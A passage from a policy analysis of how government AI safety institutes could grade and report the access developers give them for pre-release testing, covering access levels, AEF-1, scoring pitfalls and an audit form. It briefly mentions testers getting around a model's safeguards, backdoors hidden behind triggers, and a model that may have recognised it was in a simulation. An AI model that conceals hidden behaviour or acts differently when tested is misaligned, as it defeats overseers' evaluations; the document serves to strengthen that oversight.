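Level 1 may also be too low to count as "appropriate" for many models. According to the introduction to the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, developers will often need state-of-the-art methods or better, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On the researchers' own mapping, that would often mean level 2. METR (2025) similarly takes the Code's commitment on safety frameworks to mean that developers should meet and exceed best practice. Charnock and colleagues accept that following best practice or the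 state of the art may not be enough to comply.

Companies have a reason to prefer the lower reading. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a signatory that follows it complies with the EU's AI Act. If level 1 access were enough to earn this benefit, a company would avoid the work of arranging fine-tuning.

### Tests that fall below level 1

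The outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 before release did not reach level 1, although the name suggests that any serious test would. Even if Anthropic had switched off every safeguard, a week of access would have been too short to qualify.

One of the leading developers twice gave testers a quarter of the time that "best practice" calls for, even though the term is supposed to describe what developers generally accept. Charnock and colleagues may have described what companies should do more than what they did. They acknowledge that they relied on public information, so the usual practice could be better or worse than they thought.

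AISI's 2025 work on OpenAI's biological safeguards probably came closer to level 1, since it lasted months and included helpful-only models. AISI also saw classifier scores, which belong to level 2. But OpenAI didn't say how long AISI had with the final version of each model, and neither organisation reported any fine-tuning. The work therefore can't be graded with confidence, even though it is one of the best-documented cases of an institute and a developer working together.

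The scale has no grades below level 1, so a team with a fully protected model for two days would get the same result as one with white-box access for 19 days. If most tests fall below level 1, a minister would learn very little from the average level. Charnock and colleagues say that companies needn't offer the same level in every respect, so an institute could grade model access, information and time separately, with a zero for anything below level 1.

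Tying the levels to current practice also makes years harder to compare. If most developers allowed fine-tuning by 2029, it would become best practice, and a test that once reached level 2 would drop to level 1. Charnock and colleagues expect to update their levels for this reason. A government that wanted to measure progress would have to keep grading against the 2026 definitions, even if it also adopted newer ones.

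### AEF-1 and other scales

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key parts of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

Other groups have worked on related problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers try to bring out their models' abilities, and the organisation has a similar comparison for outside testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, written after consultation with 23 experts, is a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests. The government institutes have also produced guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,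 Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain and the United States.

| Scale | What it grades or guides | Usefulness for judging an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access levels, from Charnock and colleagues | The access a developer provides for tests of dangerous capabilities | Good for describing each test, but the testers' skill doesn't affect the grade |
| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | Whether an outside evaluation meets minimum conditions for access, independence and openness | Partly suitable, though its authors had third-party evaluators in mind |
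| Indicators, from the Future of Life Institute | What developers report about their testing, compared with the Code | Helps identify which developers provide least |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | How fully a developer describes its tests and their effect on its decisions | A useful model for an institute's own reports |
| Best-practice guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | How to evaluate advanced AI | Comes from the institutes' own network, but its stated aim is to support trusted adoption of AI, with third-party evaluators in a central role |

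None of these would give a government a ready-made score for AISI or CAISI. An index of developers could show that one company had refused all outside testing, even if the institute had spent months trying to persuade it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not give grades. Its report on outside assessments describes what member companies do "where appropriate", which leaves them free to decide when an assessment is needed and how deep it should go.

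AEF-1 comes closest to dealing with the whole relationship between testers and developers. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.) and recommends fine-tuning access when a model's users will be able to fine-tune it. This suits different tests better than a fixed level of access does. Testers who want to know whether the public can get past a model's filters need the public version, so it would make little sense to mark them down for lacking a helpful-only one.

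The drawback of grading access is that someone has to decide how much is sufficient. Developers will tend to think that less is enough, and testers may be tempted to agree because they want to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 can't deal with developers using future access as leverage, and that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

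Bak-Coleman harshly criticizes private evaluators with ties to the AI industry. A government institute should easily meet the conditions on payment because it has public funding. But the problem of future access applies to it just as much, because AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. His point about pending offers would also matter if an institute's staff often left to work for the companies they had tested.

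*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to projects that included joint testing exercises, and acknowledged that AEF-1 fitted some of them imperfectly. An institute could still adopt AEF-1's conditions on independence and use the access levels to describe the access it received.

An institute's access could also be compared with the access that a developer gives its own staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that draft EU rules on the Commission's evaluations would cover model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access available to the company's employees. This comparison would stay current as testing methods changed, but outsiders would find it hard to check because developers rarely publish what access their own safety teams have.

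### Two invented institutes

Suppose two institutes report on the same year. Institute A tests 12 models for five working days each, with the safeguards on and no fine-tuning. Institute B tests four models for 20 days each. All four of its tests meet every condition for level 1, and two also meet level 2.

| Measure | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 12 | 4 |
| Total days of access | 60 | 80 |
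| Tests at level 1 or above | 0 | 4 |
| Tests at level 2 | 0 | 2 |

A government that counted tests would conclude that A had done three times as much as B. B has a modest lead on total days, but that measure is also unreliable. With five more short tests, A would reach 85 days and lead on both measures, but it still wouldn't have learned what any model could do once its safeguards failed.

B probably knows much more about the dangerous abilities of its four models, but its year wasn't necessarily more useful. A's tests could show whether ordinary customers can easily misuse 12 products, and B has no information about at least eight of them. If one of those was the most capable model of the year, B's careful work on four others would do little to make up for missing it. The levels therefore complement the coverage rate but can't replace it.

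It also matters which models B examined closely. Charnock and colleagues would accept level 1 for a minor update, so B's two tests at level 2 would be a good use of time only if those models were much more capable than their predecessors. An institute could decide what level of access it needs for each model before negotiations begin, then report whether it got that level. A director who wanted a perfect record could ask for too little, so someone else should set the rule for choosing the level.

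### Why a single score would mislead

If a department combined everything into one number, very different tests could get the same score. Suppose it gives a test one point for every five days of access, two points if the safeguards are off and two more if the testers can fine-tune the model. The table shows three tests that would score the same, each of which meets the other conditions for level 1.

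| Test | Days | Safeguards off | Fine-tuning | Points | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | No | No | 6 | Below 1 |
| Q | 10 | Yes | Yes | 6 | Below 1 |
| R | 20 | Yes | No | 6 | 1 |

The testers in P had six weeks, but if the model refused their dangerous requests, they may have spent most of that time learning about its refusals. Although the testers in Q had only two weeks, they could have found an ability that prompts would never bring out. Extra time often can't make up for missing access, but giving P extra points for its extra days would assume that it can.

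Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) may be fairly easy to find with white-box access but can be very hard to find with prompts alone, even for testers who have the complete training data.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. Token probabilities, for example, give more precise results from fewer attempts. But testers with only a few days may not have time to read the information they are given. The value of each kind of access therefore depends on the others, which simple addition can't reflect.

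The ranking also depends on the choice of weights. Under the points system above, A earns one point for each of its 12 tests, or 12 in total. B earns six for each of its four tests and two more for each of the two with fine-tuning, or 28. But the department might reasonably add some points for every model tested, since seeing more models is useful.

| Extra points for each test | Institute A | Institute B |
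|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 1 | 24 | 32 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 48 | 40 |

B wins with one extra point, but A wins with three. No test result could show which number is right, because that depends on how much a minister values a brief look at another model. Publishing the weights would at least reveal this judgement, but most people would read only the total.

A minimum threshold avoids some of these problems. If a test must satisfy every condition to reach level 1, 30 days of access with the safeguards on won't qualify, and nobody has to decide how many days a helpful-only model is worth. But P and Q then fail equally, and a developer gets no credit for raising its offer from five days to 15 and has no reason to go beyond 20 unless it is aiming for level 3.

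A table of separate values preserves all these differences. Readers can see that Q was short but deep, and they can apply their own priorities. The table is harder to put in a press release, and an official could still quote only the most flattering column. A weighted score would add only false precision. The best compromise is probably to publish the whole table and use the threshold for the headline, such as "four of 12 tests reached level 1".

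### A form for each test

An institute could produce such a table by filling in the same short form after every test. The form should begin with the test's purpose, because access that is enough for one purpose can be useless for another. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly advises evaluators to state what they are testing for and what kind of user the test represents. A test that imitates a typical customer needs different access from one that imitates a skilled attacker.

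The other fields would record what the institute received and what happened afterwards. Some details could be public, but others should go only to an auditor or a parliamentary committee that can receive them in confidence.

| Field | Public | In confidence | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Whether the institute tested a final or earlier version | Name and exact version | Enter three checkpoints as three models |
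| First access | Length of the access window, in bands | Exact date | Open an account before the model works properly |
| Findings delivered | Days before release, in bands | Date and full report | Send a thin early note and the real findings later |
| Release date | Whether testing ended before outsiders began using the model | Dates of internal, partner and general release | Count only from general release |
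| Staff time | Total for the year | Hours spent on each test | Include meetings and paperwork |
| Safeguards | Which types were off | Details of the filters and the model's refusal rate | Write "reduced", however little the developer changed |
| Fine-tuning | Yes or no | Methods, data and restrictions | Allow it only on harmless examples |
| Information received | Which types | The documents and when they arrived | Send a long document on the last day |
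| Limits | A general description | Full details | Omit limits that would embarrass the developer, or blame them for poor work |
| Developer's response | Number of changes made and retested | Each flaw and its repair | Call any change a repair |

Clear definitions would prevent much of this gaming. The access window could start on the first day testers completed a run, and end when they lost access or the developer released the model. "Findings delivered" could mean the first report with enough detail for the developer's engineers to reproduce the problem. For safeguards, the form should have separate entries for refusal training and each classifier. It should also include the share of test requests the model refused, because a developer might honestly believe it had removed the refusals when many remained.

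An institute should record the developer's response in more detail than a yes or no, and could use four categories: no change, a change that nobody retested, a change that failed the retest, or a change that passed. OpenAI's repair after AISI got around GPT-5.5's safeguards would count as a change that nobody retested. With these categories, a claim that companies had "addressed" a vulnerability could no longer obscure whether the change was retested and passed.

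An institute's form should also require an answer in every field, with "not needed" as an option. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats missing documentation as a sign that something went unreported, not that it never happened. That is sensible for researchers working from public documents, but an institute knows whether it had fine-tuning access.

The developer largely controls several of the fields, including the version, the safeguards and the release date. The institute has more influence over how many hours its staff spend on the model and how soon they deliver their findings after getting access. If two institutes had the same model for 20 days, and one reported a serious flaw on day 8 and the other on day 28, they would score the same on a count of models, but a minister would learn something about the institutes themselves from the difference in timing.

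Many of these fields are normally missing from the public record. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is an example, even though it was one of the few recent tests that AISI described in detail. The record includes the release date, the fact that the cyber classifiers were off and the important limitation that the model may have recognised the simulation. It omits the date of first access, the staff time, the date AISI reported to OpenAI and any changes OpenAI made in response.

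### Who should see the answers

Private evaluators have already committed to publishing some of this information. SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, says it discloses which versions it could use, how long it had, and, if the access was too limited, the likely effect on its judgement. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable results, and it states whether any omissions affect its conclusions.

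If a company can accept these terms from a small biosecurity group, a government institute could probably publish an access window at least sometimes. The comparison is imperfect because SecureBio specialises in one subject, while AISI also handles national security information. Still, publishing the length of a test and the list of disabled safeguards would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

The institutes already accept the general principle. According to AISI, the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold hazardous test questions and ways to bypass safeguards. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators who work inside companies to be open about what access they have and the terms of the evaluation, and asks the companies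 to help them do so.

Removing models' names wouldn't always conceal their identities. There are so few leading developers that a reader could match an exact access date to a launch and work out which company had given AISI only four days. Publishing the results once a year, with the days in broad bands, would make this harder. If an institute tested only four models, it might have to publish totals and show the individual rows only to the auditor.

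Even totals would be a large improvement. An institute might report that it completed 11 tests, that four reached level 1 and that the median access window was eight working days. It could also report that developers made changes after six tests and that its staff retested in four of those cases. Parliament could compare these figures with the previous year's, and nobody could identify a model from them.

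Someone outside the institute would have to check the forms, because its director would have good reason to present a difficult year favourably. In Britain, a parliamentary committee could question the director in private about the results, and the National Audit Office, which already audits AISI's parent department, could compare the institute's dates with the developers' own records. A developer that had supplied a model late would also have something to hide, but it would have little reason to exaggerate the institute's achievements.

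The auditor should check every test instead of taking a sample. Suppose an institute misreports two of its 12 tests and the auditor examines three at random. The chance of catching at least one of the two is:

1 − (10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10) ≈ 45%

Checking all 12 would catch both, if the records are accurate, and it wouldn't take a large team. Auditors in other fields sample because they face thousands of transactions, while an AI institute may have only a dozen tests a year.
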